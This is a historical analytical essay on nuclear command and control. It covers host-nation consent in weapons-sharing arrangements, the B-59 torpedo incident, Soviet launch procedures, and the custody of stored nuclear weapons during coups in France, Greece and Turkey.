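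In June 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that American officials were discussing the deployment of nuclear-capable aircraft to more NATO countries. Poland and the Baltic states were the most interested, though an agreement was not imminent. Poland and Lithuania confirmed that they were talking to the United States about their role. On June 17 Finland's parliament lifted a national ban on nuclear weapons. Finland can still refuse any particular deployment, but a future government can no longer justify a refusal by saying that the law requires it.

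A country can host aircraft without storing bombs, or store bombs without taking part in flying them. If American crews flew American aircraft from a Polish base, Poland could veto the stationing, but its say over use would depend on what it got written into the agreement. Italy's experience suggests that Poland should settle the text before it provides the storage, while Washington still needs something from it. Poland may have less leverage than Italy had, because it wants the deployment as a guarantee against Russia and may fear that hard bargaining would discourage the Americans.

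No new host country would get a veto over withdrawal. On June 18, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a six-month review of American bases and forces in Europe. The same day, the Nuclear Planning Group issued its first statement on nuclear deterrence since 2007 and agreed to modernize NATO's nuclear capabilities.

France has offered a different arrangement, "forward deterrence", under which its nuclear aircraft could deploy temporarily in allied countries. Ford (2026), in *A New Force Posture Concept for Europeanizing Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that this would mainly help French aircraft survive an attack on their home bases. A host could refuse the aircraft but should not expect a vote on their use, because France insists on making its own nuclear decisions.

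### Russian weapons in Belarus

Vladimir Putin announced in March 2023 that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, and argued that the United States had done the same with its allies for decades. The two arrangements are broadly similar. Russia had refitted ten Belarusian aircraft to carry nuclear weapons and supplied Belarus with Iskander missiles, but would keep the warheads itself. When the two countries' defence ministers signed the documents that May, Russia's Sergei Shoigu said that Moscow would retain control of the weapons and the decision to use them.

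The Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, has claimed more control. In October 2024 he told the BBC that Putin would never use the weapons in Belarus without his consent. That December he asked Putin for Oreshnik missiles, which can carry nuclear warheads, on condition that Belarus choose their targets. Putin replied that the missiles would belong to Russia's strategic forces but Belarus could choose the targets. In December 2025 Russia said the missiles had entered service in Belarus.

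Shoigu and Lukashenko could both have been telling the truth if Putin has given a non-binding personal assurance. Neither Russia nor Belarus has published a text that makes Belarusian agreement a condition of use, as Italy's notes did for Italian agreement, and no public evidence shows that Belarus holds a key or code. Choosing targets is a limited power when Russian crews fire the missiles, much like the role in Polaris targeting that Italy and Turkey got in place of the Jupiters.

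Belarus could in principle refuse to let its own pilots fly. But President Lukashenko has depended heavily on Moscow since it backed him against mass protests in 2020, so he might not feel able to refuse.

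## Central release and officer consent in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union gave Cuba no share of control over the nuclear weapons it placed there in 1962. Soviet forces on the island had 98 tactical warheads for short-range use against an invasion, and Moscow worried about how much its own officers could do with them without permission.

### Tactical warheads in Cuba

The arsenal consisted of 80 warheads for cruise missiles with a range of 111 miles, 12 warheads for short-range Luna rockets, and 6 bombs, according to the National Security Archive (2013). American intelligence detected none of them. General Issa Pliyev, who commanded the Soviet forces in Cuba, also had longer-range missiles that could reach the United States, but he could fire those only on a direct order from Moscow. The Archive believes his officers could not physically launch them without codes from Moscow.

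The codes may have shown only that an order was genuine. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes early Soviet practice, in which the General Staff gave each unit a code in advance and the unit compared it with the code in the order. The weapons did not yet have blocking devices, the Soviet counterpart of American permissive action links. A code of this kind does not stop a crew from using a weapon without an order.

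The rule for the tactical weapons is harder to establish. A draft order of September 8, 1962 would have allowed Pliyev to use them if the Americans attacked and he could not reach Moscow, but the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it. However, General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the deployment, said in 1992 that Malinovsky had given commanders the same permission orally before they left, and other veterans have said so too.

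On October 22, the day Kennedy announced the naval blockade, Malinovsky told Pliyev to prepare to repel an invasion with all his forces except the long-range missile division and the nuclear warheads. Five days later Malinovsky wrote, "We categorically confirm that you are prohibited from using nuclear weapons" without orders from Moscow (Malinovsky, 1962, *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*).

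The Archive takes this telegram as indirect support for Gribkov, since it shows Moscow feared that officers would use the weapons on their own. That is plausible, but the word "confirm" suggests that Malinovsky was repeating a ban, perhaps the one of October 22. By October 27, the commanders had lost any permission they had in September.

The ban was still only an order. A missile unit first had to get warheads from stores run by another officer, Nikolai Beloborodov, but the commanders certainly could have launched them. The Archive's editors think the commanders would have fired them in the first salvo against an American landing. This is a guess about whether officers under bombardment would have obeyed a telegram, and it seems more confident than the evidence allows.

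After Khrushchev promised on October 28 to withdraw the "offensive" weapons, his deputy Anastas Mikoyan planned to leave the tactical ones in Cuba and train Cubans to take them over. Mikoyan changed his mind because Fidel Castro ordered his gunners to fire at low-flying American aircraft and wrote to Cuba's representative at the United Nations that the country possessed tactical nuclear weapons. On November 22 Mikoyan told Castro that an unpublished Soviet law forbade the transfer, a law he had probably made up. Castro begged to keep the warheads but could not stop their removal, just as Turkey could not stop Washington from trading away the Jupiter missiles based there. The last warheads left Cuba on December 1.

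### Whose consent the torpedo on B-59 needed

Malinovsky's telegram of October 27 listed missiles, cruise missiles, Luna rockets and aircraft, but not torpedoes. Four diesel submarines had left northern Russia for Cuba on October 1, under the direct command of the naval staff in Moscow. Each carried one torpedo with a warhead of about 15 kilotons, close to the power of the Hiroshima bomb, and a special officer to look after it. Podvig notes that crews took custody of naval weapons once these were aboard, so neither separate storage nor a lock prevented a captain from using his torpedo.

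Accounts of the rules for using it contradict one another:

- Only a special order from the defence minister could permit its use. Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, takes this from the Russian journalist Aleksandr Mozgovoi, who interviewed seventeen submarine veterans.
- The captains had oral instructions to fire it if the Americans attacked and holed the hull, according to the National Security Archive (2012).
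- On the submarine B-59, the three senior officers had made a private pact to decide for themselves if they could not get through to Moscow, according to Arms Control Wonk (2010).

The pact seems to be the source of the popular story that a launch needed three votes and that Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, cast the only "no". Nobody seems to have published a written rule requiring three officers to agree. Arkhipov later quoted the written battle instructions, but only the part on conventional weapons, which a captain could use if the navy's commander-in-chief ordered it or if someone attacked the submarine. The written rule for the nuclear torpedo is unlikely to have been looser, so it most probably required Moscow's permission, though oral instructions may have weakened that requirement.

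A story from B-130, another of the four submarines, supports the same conclusion. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) repeats an account in which the captain ordered his torpedoes readied, mainly to impress the political officer. The officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo warned him that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters. But the story comes from a book that Drent criticizes for its invented dialogue. A fifth submarine, B-75, carried two nuclear torpedoes and had broader orders. It was to defend Soviet transport ships with any weapons if the Americans attacked them.

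Contacting Moscow was difficult in any case. Moscow broadcast to the submarines at midnight Moscow time, or four in the afternoon off Cuba, so a captain had to raise an antenna in daylight, with American aircraft overhead, to listen. One captain needed forty-eight attempts to get a report through. Meanwhile, the US Navy was dropping small explosive charges to signal the submarines to surface. Washington had told the Soviet government what the signal meant, and Drent thinks B-59's captain had received the explanation, but the submarine commanders said in later interviews that it never reached them.

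In *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, Savranskaya (2005) studied these conditions using interviews and newly released documents. She concluded that bad communications and failing equipment might more than once have led commanders to consider using nuclear torpedoes.

### What the witnesses saw

By October 27, B-59's batteries were nearly flat, the temperature in its compartments was between 45 and 60°C, and men on duty were fainting. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team, recalled in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* that after an unusually strong explosion, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, summoned the officer assigned to the nuclear torpedo and told him to make it ready. Savitsky shouted that the war might already have started and that they would sink all the American ships. Then he consulted Arkhipov and the deputy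 political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov doesn't mention a vote or a veto.

Other witnesses describe a crisis on the surface later that night. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine, said in 2012 that low-flying aircraft and searchlights had convinced Savitsky that he was under attack. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signaling, called Savitsky back and calmed him. According to the National Security Archive, the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

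The preparations to fire may have gone further than that. Anatoly Leonenko, a torpedo officer aboard B-59, remembered Savitsky ordering the weapon prepared in tube 1 and aimed at an American destroyer, the *Cony*. He also recalled that the crew had to close the tube doors once the danger had passed. Peace News summarizes his account from a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy.

Arkhipov was the only man from the conning tower to describe the scene in public, but he did not mention a nuclear torpedo on board or any part he had played himself. He told a Moscow conference that the lights had blinded the captain, Savitsky, who "physically could not give any orders" (Arkhipov, 1997, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*). When Savitsky could see again, it was clear that the aircraft was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov was furious about a 1995 newspaper article that had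 revealed the incident, and thought its purpose was to discredit the Soviet navy. But he did say that a captain could have dived on instinct, and that once underwater nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been aiming at them.

The gunfire is doubtful. Drent points out that the American carrier aircraft had no machine guns. A larger patrol aircraft dropped flares to light its photographs, and the crew may have mistaken these for gunfire. A signaler on the *Cony* remembered the flares as blinding. The evidence for the order is stronger than it once was. In 2002 the other submarine captains did not believe Savitsky had given it, but Leonenko and the head of navigation, Viktor Mikhailov, have since said he did. Savitsky may also have lost his nerve twice, once underwater and once on the surface, which would reconcile most of the accounts.

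Arkhipov was aboard B-59 because the navy had spread the brigade's staff over the four submarines. He held the same rank as Savitsky, the captain, and did not serve under him, so he could contradict him more easily than the crew could. If Ketov is right, Arkhipov also knew what the signal said when Savitsky did not, because Arkhipov had stayed on the tower long enough to read it. He was a useful second checker because he had his own evidence, like an airman who reads the markings on a missile without having seen the schedule. Plokhy, in *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think*, credits the world's survival mostly to "sheer luck". The blocked stairway was luck, but Arkhipov also judged the situation correctly. B-59 is a good argument for requiring a second officer of equal rank on every submarine, though a designer cannot ensure that this officer will see the evidence he needs.

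### Barriers to a launch order

The Soviet Union later relied much less on the judgment of officers at sea. For land-based weapons, it had started with separate custody. From 1958 the defence ministry's 12th Main Directorate kept the warheads in its own stores, and early missiles stood on duty without them. The directorate's troops would fit the warheads only on an order. This ended for silo missiles in the second half of the 1960s, when the troops began fitting the warhead at once and handing the armed missile to its crew.

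A different barrier was then needed. The designers wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, one of them told Podvig. Nobody can test a system against a target like that, but it does show how seriously they took the "never" side of the always/never dilemma. In the system they built, a launch order cannot physically reach the weapons in peacetime. Podvig reconstructs the procedure partly from the work of Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer:

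1. The early-warning system reports an attack and classifies it as a single missile, a group or a massive launch. Duty officers check the report.
2. The General Staff's command post sets up a conference call, which is believed to include the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Each has a briefcase, called a Cheget, that contains a terminal.
3. If they agree, they send a preliminary command. This connects the communication lines that would carry a launch order, but launches nothing.
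4. The General Staff waits for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on the country's own territory.
5. The leaders then decide whether to launch. If they do, the command post sends the order together with the codes that unblock the weapons.

Podvig considers it almost certain that the Soviet general secretary, the leader of the Communist Party, could not order a launch alone, whereas an American president can order one without anyone's agreement.

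A first strike had an extra safeguard, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited. The system would not release a launch order without a "missile attack" signal from the early-warning system. To strike first, the president and the defence minister would both have to order someone at the central command post to generate the signal by hand. The defence minister could therefore stop a president who wanted to start a nuclear war. Peters's bill in the US Congress would give the defense secretary a similar role, but only on questions of validity and legality. Almost no public information exists about the Russian system, according to the chapter, so its details deserve some caution.

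### What each briefcase holder could do alone

The General Staff's codes may matter more than the briefcases, which attract most of the attention. Blair (1993) wrote that the military held every code required for an all-out attack and, contrary to common belief, did not need codes from the president. He repeated this to the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, adding that the General Staff could start a missile attack with or without political permission.

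Blair and Podvig are compatible if Podvig is describing what the rules demand and Blair what the equipment allows. It is harder to reconcile the accounts of what the briefcases did:

- Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* lists the president, the defence minister "or" the chief of the General Staff as sources of permission, which would make any one of them sufficient.
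- The Moscow Times cites a Russian prosecutor, Valentin Stepankov, who said the three briefcases were identical and that each holder could use the codes to authorize a launch.
- The physicist Roald Sagdeyev told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the chief of staff had to combine two sets of codes, one from the president and one from the defence minister.

The table gives the most probable reading.

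| Holder | Part in the procedure | What the holder could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| President | Joins the call and authorizes the preliminary command and the launch | Withhold permission, but probably not launch. By Blair's account, could not physically stop the General Staff |
| Defence minister | Joins the call and has to agree to a first strike | Refuse a first strike. Could launch alone only if one briefcase was enough and the General Staff obeyed |
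| Chief of the General Staff | Joins the call, and his staff sends the order and the codes | By Blair's account, launch without permission, if his own staff obeyed |
| Missile crew | Carries out the order | Nothing, once the weapons had blocking devices |

The General Staff's codes kept the crews, who were the most likely to act on a rumor or in a panic, from launching on their own. The codes did not protect the president against the officers who kept them. The crews would not have been much of a check on those officers either, because a backup system called Perimeter could send launch commands straight to missiles in their silos.

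### August 1991

On August 18, 1991, a group of senior officials cut off President Mikhail Gorbachev's communications at his holiday home in Crimea, and the officers who carried his nuclear briefcase soon took it back to Moscow. The defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, was one of the plotters. The chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, also supported the coup, according to the Los Angeles Times. Yazov and Moiseyev each had a briefcase, so the plotters had two and probably Gorbachev's as well.

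Blair told the American commission that for three days Yazov and Moiseyev held the power to launch. The procedure still formally required a president, but requiring three people to agree gives little protection when two of them can help choose the third. The vice president, Gennady Yanayev, had declared himself acting president, and the duty officers at the command post would have had to decide whether to accept him as president.

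Soon after the coup failed, Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper that he had changed the codes while Gorbachev was out of action, which made all three briefcases useless. He had an obvious motive to present himself as the man who had kept the weapons safe. If his account was true, it proved Blair's point, because an officer who can cancel the president's codes on his own initiative controls the system, whatever the briefcases are supposed to do.

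General Yuri Maksimov, the head of the rocket forces, reportedly sent mobile missiles back to their garrisons, where they would look less threatening. By some accounts, he and the heads of the navy and air force also agreed not to carry out a launch order from the coup plotters. Those accounts, too, came out after the coup had failed.

No one is known to have tried to use a nuclear weapon during the coup, so there is little basis for crediting these officers with preventing a disaster. The plotters wanted to control Moscow, and missiles could not help them do that. The formal division of authority had broken down at the top, but we can't tell from this episode whether the codes or the commanders would have stopped an actual order. Blair warned at the time that the greatest risk was a breakdown of control and rational decision-making among the leaders, and the Soviet system had no safeguard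 against that.

### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On January 25, 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews, who reported a possible missile. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Some Russian commentators suspected him of trying to distract the public from the war in Chechnya.

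The launch procedure casts doubt on popular accounts that Yeltsin was minutes from launching a nuclear war. According to the 2001 chapter, a warning from the early-warning system can itself activate the leaders' terminals, so an active briefcase means only that the leaders may have begun to confer. Yeltsin and his military chiefs would still have had to send the preliminary command and then a launch order, and as far as is publicly known, they sent neither. The radar had also detected just one rocket, and Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate even after a single nuclear explosion.

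In September 1983, Soviet satellites seemed to show several missiles coming from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the warning was false, which probably kept the alarm from going higher. If he had judged it real, the leaders would still have had to agree on the preliminary command, and the General Staff would then have waited for explosions, which would not have come.

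The formal procedure seems to have protected against false alarms more than the codes or any one officer's restraint did. That protection depended on Soviet leaders being willing to wait for the first explosions before retaliating, and sources disagree about whether they were. The Federation of American Scientists describes the Soviet system as built to launch on warning, before incoming missiles land. The 2001 chapter also treats launch on warning as a main option, but Podvig argued in 2025 that the Soviet Union had rejected it as its primary plan.

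Central control also depended on the equipment. Blair (1997) reported that many of the radars had stopped working, that the briefcases were falling into disrepair and that control devices sometimes switched to combat mode for no apparent reason. Blair also reported that seven times in the fall of 1996, thieves severely disrupted work at some nuclear weapons centers by trying to steal communication cables for their copper.

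Russia has since replaced parts of this system. In December 2014 it opened a new national command center with a section for the nuclear forces, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2019). Since 2020 its doctrine has reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 revision extended this to mass launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that the policy change is partly meant to keep enemies guessing, and that the basic procedure has not changed. If Russia did launch on warning, however, it would no longer wait for explosions, and the people on the call would have only a few minutes to tell a research rocket from an attack.

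## Nuclear weapons stored in countries facing coups and wars

During the Soviet coup of 1991, the fear was that plotters in Moscow might send a launch order. A coup or a war can also put weapons within reach of unauthorized people. Custody then depends on guards who may be outnumbered, cut off or unsure whom to obey. The table lists five such crises. France owned the device in Algeria, and the United States owned the weapons in Greece and Turkey.

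| Crisis | On site | Guards | What the owner did | Main obstacle to a seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reggane, French Algeria, April 1961 | One plutonium device awaiting a test | A company of French soldiers and a platoon of gendarmes | Exploded it early | Distance, and parts kept in separate places |
| Greece, April 1967 | American nuclear weapons | American custodians on Greek soil | No special measures on public record | The new rulers' need for American support |
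| Greece and Turkey, July 1974 | American nuclear weapons in both countries | American custodians | Probably took warheads off aircraft and missiles | Custodians, locks and the likely American reaction |
| Turkey, summer 1975 | American nuclear weapons | American custodians | Discussed a quiet removal | Turkish restraint, and guards with permission to shoot |
| Incirlik, Turkey, July 2016 | About 50 bombs, by outside estimates | American troops inside a Turkish base | Left them in place | Guards, vaults and coded locks |

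### The test at Reggane

On the night of April 21, 1961, four French generals began a revolt in Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. About 1,000 miles to the south, at Reggane in the Sahara, scientists were preparing France's fourth nuclear test. They exploded the device at dawn on April 25. According to the popular story, retold in Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012), they rushed the test to keep the bomb from the rebels. Brian Jenkins, an expert on terrorism, once repeated this story but dropped it after talking to former French officials. The fullest account is Bruno Tertrais's chapter in *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013), which finds some truth in both the story and the doubts about it.

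France had planned the test long before the revolt, first for April 24 or later and then for May 1, because the device needed more work. De Gaulle learned of the revolt early on April 22 and brought the test forward. The rebels' leader, General Maurice Challe, telephoned General Jean Thiry, who was in charge of the test, and asked him not to set off the bomb but to "keep it for us, it will always be useful". The quotation comes from the memoirs of Yves Rocard, a leading scientist in the program. Thiry, who knew Challe well from the air force, gave a vague answer and hesitated for about a day.

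The chain of command made it easy to hesitate. Thiry's test group answered to Paris, but the base answered to the army's Sahara command for defense and got its supplies from Algiers. On April 23 the Sahara commander, General Gustave Mentré, sided with the rebels, and his headquarters ordered every unit in the region to obey Challe. Colonel Celerier, who ran the base, therefore had a rebel as his regular superior on defense. Another 424 soldiers had arrived for an exercise during the test, and some of the troops on site openly sympathized with the revolt. Celerier kept the armored units out in the desert on the pretext of the exercise.

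Thiry settled on April 25, partly because the forecast for the day before was bad. By one account, the engineers sent out an empty convoy under guard and drove the core of the device to the test tower in a small Citroën. An essay in Jadaliyya (2022) describes how this grew into a legend about a complete bomb that traveled by car from the port of Algiers. Sand winds then picked up, but Thiry went ahead anyway. The device yielded about one kiloton, though its designers had expected 6 to 18. The generals in Algiers had given up about four hours before the test, but nobody at Reggane knew.

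Officials close to de Gaulle later said that he had wanted to show the rebels and the world who was in charge. Tertrais finds this convincing, because a president who feared losing the device would have ordered its immediate destruction. The exercise also went ahead as planned. But the engineer Pierre Billaud said that the sand winds would normally have been a reason to postpone. Thiry's decision makes more sense if he also feared that someone might seize the device. Paris thus chose the early date mainly as a political gesture, though the popular story is closer to describing the motives of the men at the site.

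The rebels would have had great difficulty taking a usable weapon. They could count on six regiments and needed them to hold the coastal cities. At Reggane, the core and the explosives were in separate stores 200 to 300 meters apart, and the final assembly machinery was in the test tower some 50 kilometers away. Anyone who captured all of it would have had test apparatus that nobody could carry off and detonate at will. Tertrais concludes that the device was never really at risk, but also notes that the rebels' best course would have been to win the revolt and let the base join them. Thiry would then have had to decide which of two governments owned the device, and better physical security would not have helped him decide.

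China may have gone through something similar during the Cultural Revolution, though the evidence is thinner. Around December 1966 the Communist Party leader in Xinjiang is believed to have hinted that he might seize the nuclear test site there, and a test a year later apparently fizzled because the detonation was rushed. Since 1964, China has kept its warheads under an organization separate from the missile units. Mark Stokes, who wrote the book's chapter on China, thinks the turmoil helped to entrench this system. The separation means that a rebellious missile brigade would have no warheads to threaten anyone with, but also that brigades would need time to get ready in a war.

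### Greece and Turkey from 1967 to 1975

Army officers overthrew the Greek government on April 21, 1967. Talbot, the American ambassador, saw little danger of fighting. He reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in Greece to the Department of State* that the military leaders all professed loyalty to the king and NATO, and that there was no sign of resistance. There seems to be no public record of extra measures to protect American nuclear weapons that day.

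The most likely explanation is that the new rulers would have lost American backing if they had attacked American custodians. *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank*, a history from the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, describes them as staunch anticommunists who relied on that backing for their legitimacy at home. This kind of protection lasts only as long as the incentive does. By 1973 the CIA thought the junta's leader cooperated only when his interests closely matched Washington's. That November, Brigadier General Dimitrios Ioannidis, who was harder to deal with, overthrew him.

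On July 15, 1974, Ioannidis organized a coup in Cyprus, and Turkey invaded the island five days later. Greece and Turkey, where the United States kept nuclear weapons, were now close to war. Defense Secretary Schlesinger considered the Greek junta dangerously unpredictable and did not know how far Turkey would go. As Turkish troops landed, he sent the American command in Europe an order about aircraft in both countries and surface-to-air missiles in Greece.

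Censors blacked out the key words of that order in the OSD Historical Office's account. The remaining words, "from surface-to-air missiles in Greece", suggest that Schlesinger wanted the nuclear warheads removed. Secretary of State Kissinger told the British foreign secretary that the nuclear weapons in Greece and Turkey "had been secured", according to a record the National Security Archive published in 2019. "Secured" could mean anything from posting more guards to moving the weapons away.

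Schlesinger had some reason to worry that the Greeks might seize the nuclear weapons. In the same days, Greece commandeered an American merchant ship and the ten barges of munitions it was towing, three of which were meant for Turkey. A government that takes an ally's conventional munitions in a crisis might also consider taking its nuclear weapons, although the Greeks would have had to get past American soldiers and would have faced far worse political consequences. The junta collapsed within days, so its intentions no longer mattered.

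A quieter but better documented scare followed in Turkey the next year. Congress had cut off military aid because Turkey had used American arms in Cyprus. When the House of Representatives refused to relax the embargo in July 1975, Turkey suspended American operations at four intelligence sites and a navigation station. It left Incirlik air base open, but only for NATO work.

On August 9, Schlesinger and General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, discussed the nuclear weapons with President Gerald Ford. Brown said that "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas", presumably the storage sites. He said an American officer who lost contact with the outside could choose to start shooting, and he wanted to withdraw that permission except in an obvious raid. Schlesinger suggested telling the Turkish government that there had been some "mistake" and then getting the weapons out.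 Turkey made no move against the weapons, and Brown thought the Turks had behaved very responsibly.

The greatest danger that summer may have been a misunderstanding. Two lost Turkish soldiers, a dead telephone line and a nervous American lieutenant could have led to a gunfight between allies beside stored nuclear weapons, even if neither government wanted one.

### Incirlik in July 2016

On the night of July 15, 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdogan. The government said that some of the plotters had flown from Incirlik, a base that American and Turkish forces share. The next morning it cut off the base's electricity and stopped all flights. An official quoted by Fortune (2016) said Turkey wanted to make sure nobody used the base for further attacks on civilians. Police arrested the Turkish commander of the base, General Bekir Ercan Van, for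 complicity in the coup. Van had asked the Americans for asylum, but they refused.

The coup attempt immediately alarmed commentators. The Guardian's *Turkey coup attempt raises fears over safety of US nuclear stockpile* (2016) cast doubt on whether any security upgrade could offset the risk of keeping an estimated 50 bombs in 21 vaults at such a volatile site. Business Insider ran the headline *50 H-bombs are 'waiting to be used or misused'*. The Stimson Center, a research group in Washington, questioned whether the bombs should stay there.

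*Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (2016) gives a calmer account from Americans at the base. Turkish police occasionally drove in to arrest someone, but they never questioned American personnel or searched American facilities. The Americans had plenty of food and water. American flights had resumed by the Sunday after the coup attempt. The base ran on backup generators until power returned the following Friday, according to WGBH's *Power finally restored at Turkey's key air base for US operations* (2017). No public evidence shows that anyone tried to reach the bombs.

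An intruder would have had to get past a perimeter upgraded in 2015 with double fences, cameras and intrusion sensors, and then past the American troops guarding the area inside it, according to *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey*, a briefing for Congress (Woolf, 2016). The bombs lay in vaults beneath aircraft shelters. Each was about twelve feet long, too heavy to move without proper equipment, and reportedly had a permissive action link. Woolf adds that Turkey had no aircraft of its own ready to carry the bombs and did not let the United States base any there, so in a war allied aircraft would have had to fly in to collect them.

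### How real the danger was

No one captured a nuclear weapon in any of these crises. Woolf acknowledges that a determined group with inside help might get into a vault and eventually defeat the lock. But she rates its chance of success as extremely low, because American and NATO forces would be using every means to get the bomb back. Her reasoning seems sound for a terrorist group or a few mutinous officers.

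Protection against break-ins works less well against a government. Leonard Spector, who studied the spread of nuclear weapons, argued in 1987 that they can change hands when political control shifts over the territory where they are. Nobody has to break in if the guards accept the new rulers. Sokolski and Tertrais add that four of the nine states known to have built nuclear weapons have had severe political crises that affected nuclear security or control. Such crises are therefore common, but the count gives little indication of how close any of these states came to losing a weapon. It also concerns states that guard their own weapons. A foreign custodian has an advantage here, because American custodians in Turkey do not change sides when the Turkish government does.

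But a foreign custodian also depends on the host. For part of July 16, 2016, the Turkish government controlled Incirlik's gates, mains electricity and airspace. Even with every vault secure, the United States could not have flown the bombs out without Turkey's permission or a confrontation with an ally. During a crisis, the owner may be able to keep the weapons safe and still be unable to decide where they go. This is a stronger criticism of the arrangement than the warnings about a stolen hydrogen bomb, which were exaggerated.

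A captor might also benefit from a weapon it could not set off. An officer at the Reggane base recalled fears that the rebels would use the device for blackmail, at least through the press. A coup leader who announced that he had the bomb might win over wavering units before anyone knew whether it worked.

### What an outside owner can do

The most obvious response is to reinforce the guards. This helps against a raid by one faction, but the troops may arrive too late. During the Cyprus crisis, Brown estimated that a company in Europe could start moving in 12 hours and that a battalion would need 60. One or two battalions from the United States could land on Cyprus in 18 hours. Reinforcements for a storage site in Greece or Turkey would probably have taken about as long, and they might have needed the host's permission to land. The existing guards and locks would have had to hold out for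 most of a day, several times the delay that engineers expected from the Jupiter lock of 1962. More armed foreigners at the site also give the host's soldiers more reason to feel threatened.

An owner can take weapons off alert, as Schlesinger apparently did in 1974, by moving them from the host's aircraft and missiles to guarded stores. The owner can reverse this later, but in the meantime the weapons are less ready for use. In July 1974 this weakened NATO's southern flank while American officials were also watching a Soviet airborne division that had gone on alert. A host at war may also resent the step, since it shows that the owner does not fully trust the host. Schlesinger received reports that the Turks were not cooperating fully with American efforts.

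Disabling the weapons protects best against a captor who wants to use them soon. Custodians can do it without a runway or the host's consent, but it may be impossible to undo. If they need approval from headquarters, the order may not reach them in time, but if they are allowed to act alone, an officer cut off by a failed telephone line could wreck an arsenal unnecessarily. A weapon that disables itself reversibly would make such a mistake less damaging, provided that the captor cannot re-enable it.

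Removing the weapons ends the danger at that site, but they are more exposed in transit than in a vault. In January 1990, rebels in Azerbaijan stormed the perimeter of an army base and tried to steal nuclear weapons, according to an account that Tertrais cites. Moscow then hurriedly withdrew its short-range weapons from the smaller Soviet republics. During these withdrawals, troops fired shots when a crowd tried to rush a plane loaded with nuclear weapons. Bunn, in *Beyond Crises*, describes soldiers using cannon fire to cut a trench in a runway, apparently in the same episode. The congressional committee that toured NATO's bases in 1960 had wanted at least two American guards with every weapon in transit, whatever the host country provided, according to a State Department summary published by the National Security Archive.

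Removing the weapons also signals to the host that the owner no longer trusts it. Woolf warned that moving the bombs from Incirlik might make Turkey doubt America's commitment to its defense, and that any new host would have to agree to take them. Even rumors of a removal can cause friction. After Turkey's 1960 coup, staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy claimed that Norstad, then NATO's commander, had twice almost ordered an evacuation. Norstad denied it and said officers had only reviewed their routine plans.

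Leaving the weapons in place avoids all these problems, and the United States did so in 2016. Truthdig's *Turks Briefly Block Access to U.S. Air Base and Nuclear Bombs* (2016) quotes a report in which the Pentagon's spokesman said it had taken the steps needed to keep everything it controlled in Turkey safe. The choice was defensible, because Turkey's government had survived and nobody had threatened the vaults. But keeping the bombs there gave Turkey possible leverage over the United States. After the 1975 closures, Schlesinger said the Turks had learned their "blackmail power over U.S. facilities". The same worry returned in October 2019, when the two countries quarreled over Syria.

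The best time to remove weapons is before a crisis, while the runway is open and nobody is shooting, but the owner then has the least reason to offend its host. Schlesinger suggested getting around this by pleading a mistake. A more honest method would be to move weapons in and out regularly for maintenance, with the host's agreement. The host would be used to seeing them leave, and the custodians would have practiced moving them. If the host government began to look unsteady, the owner could move the next departure up and delay the return.

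## Planning for a key holder who cannot be reached

A custodian who loses contact with headquarters can usually keep a weapon safe by doing nothing, but a force that has to retaliate must still be able to fire. If it can fire only with one person's consent, an enemy can disable it by killing or isolating that person, which is much easier than destroying every missile and submarine. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all made exceptions to the consent requirement for this case and kept them secret for years.

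### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

President Eisenhower built the American exception in stages. In late 1956 he let air defense forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States, and in May 1957 he approved broader guidelines. In late 1959 he approved instructions for the heads of the Atlantic, European and Strategic Air commands, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). President Johnson approved an updated version in March 1964 that he understood to be "basically the same". The table follows the *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*, a summary that Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote for Johnson that September.

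| Emergency | Must the commander try to reach the president? | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States from air or space | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack from the sea | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
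| Nuclear attack on the United States that calls for retaliation | Yes, with every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | Yes, with every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

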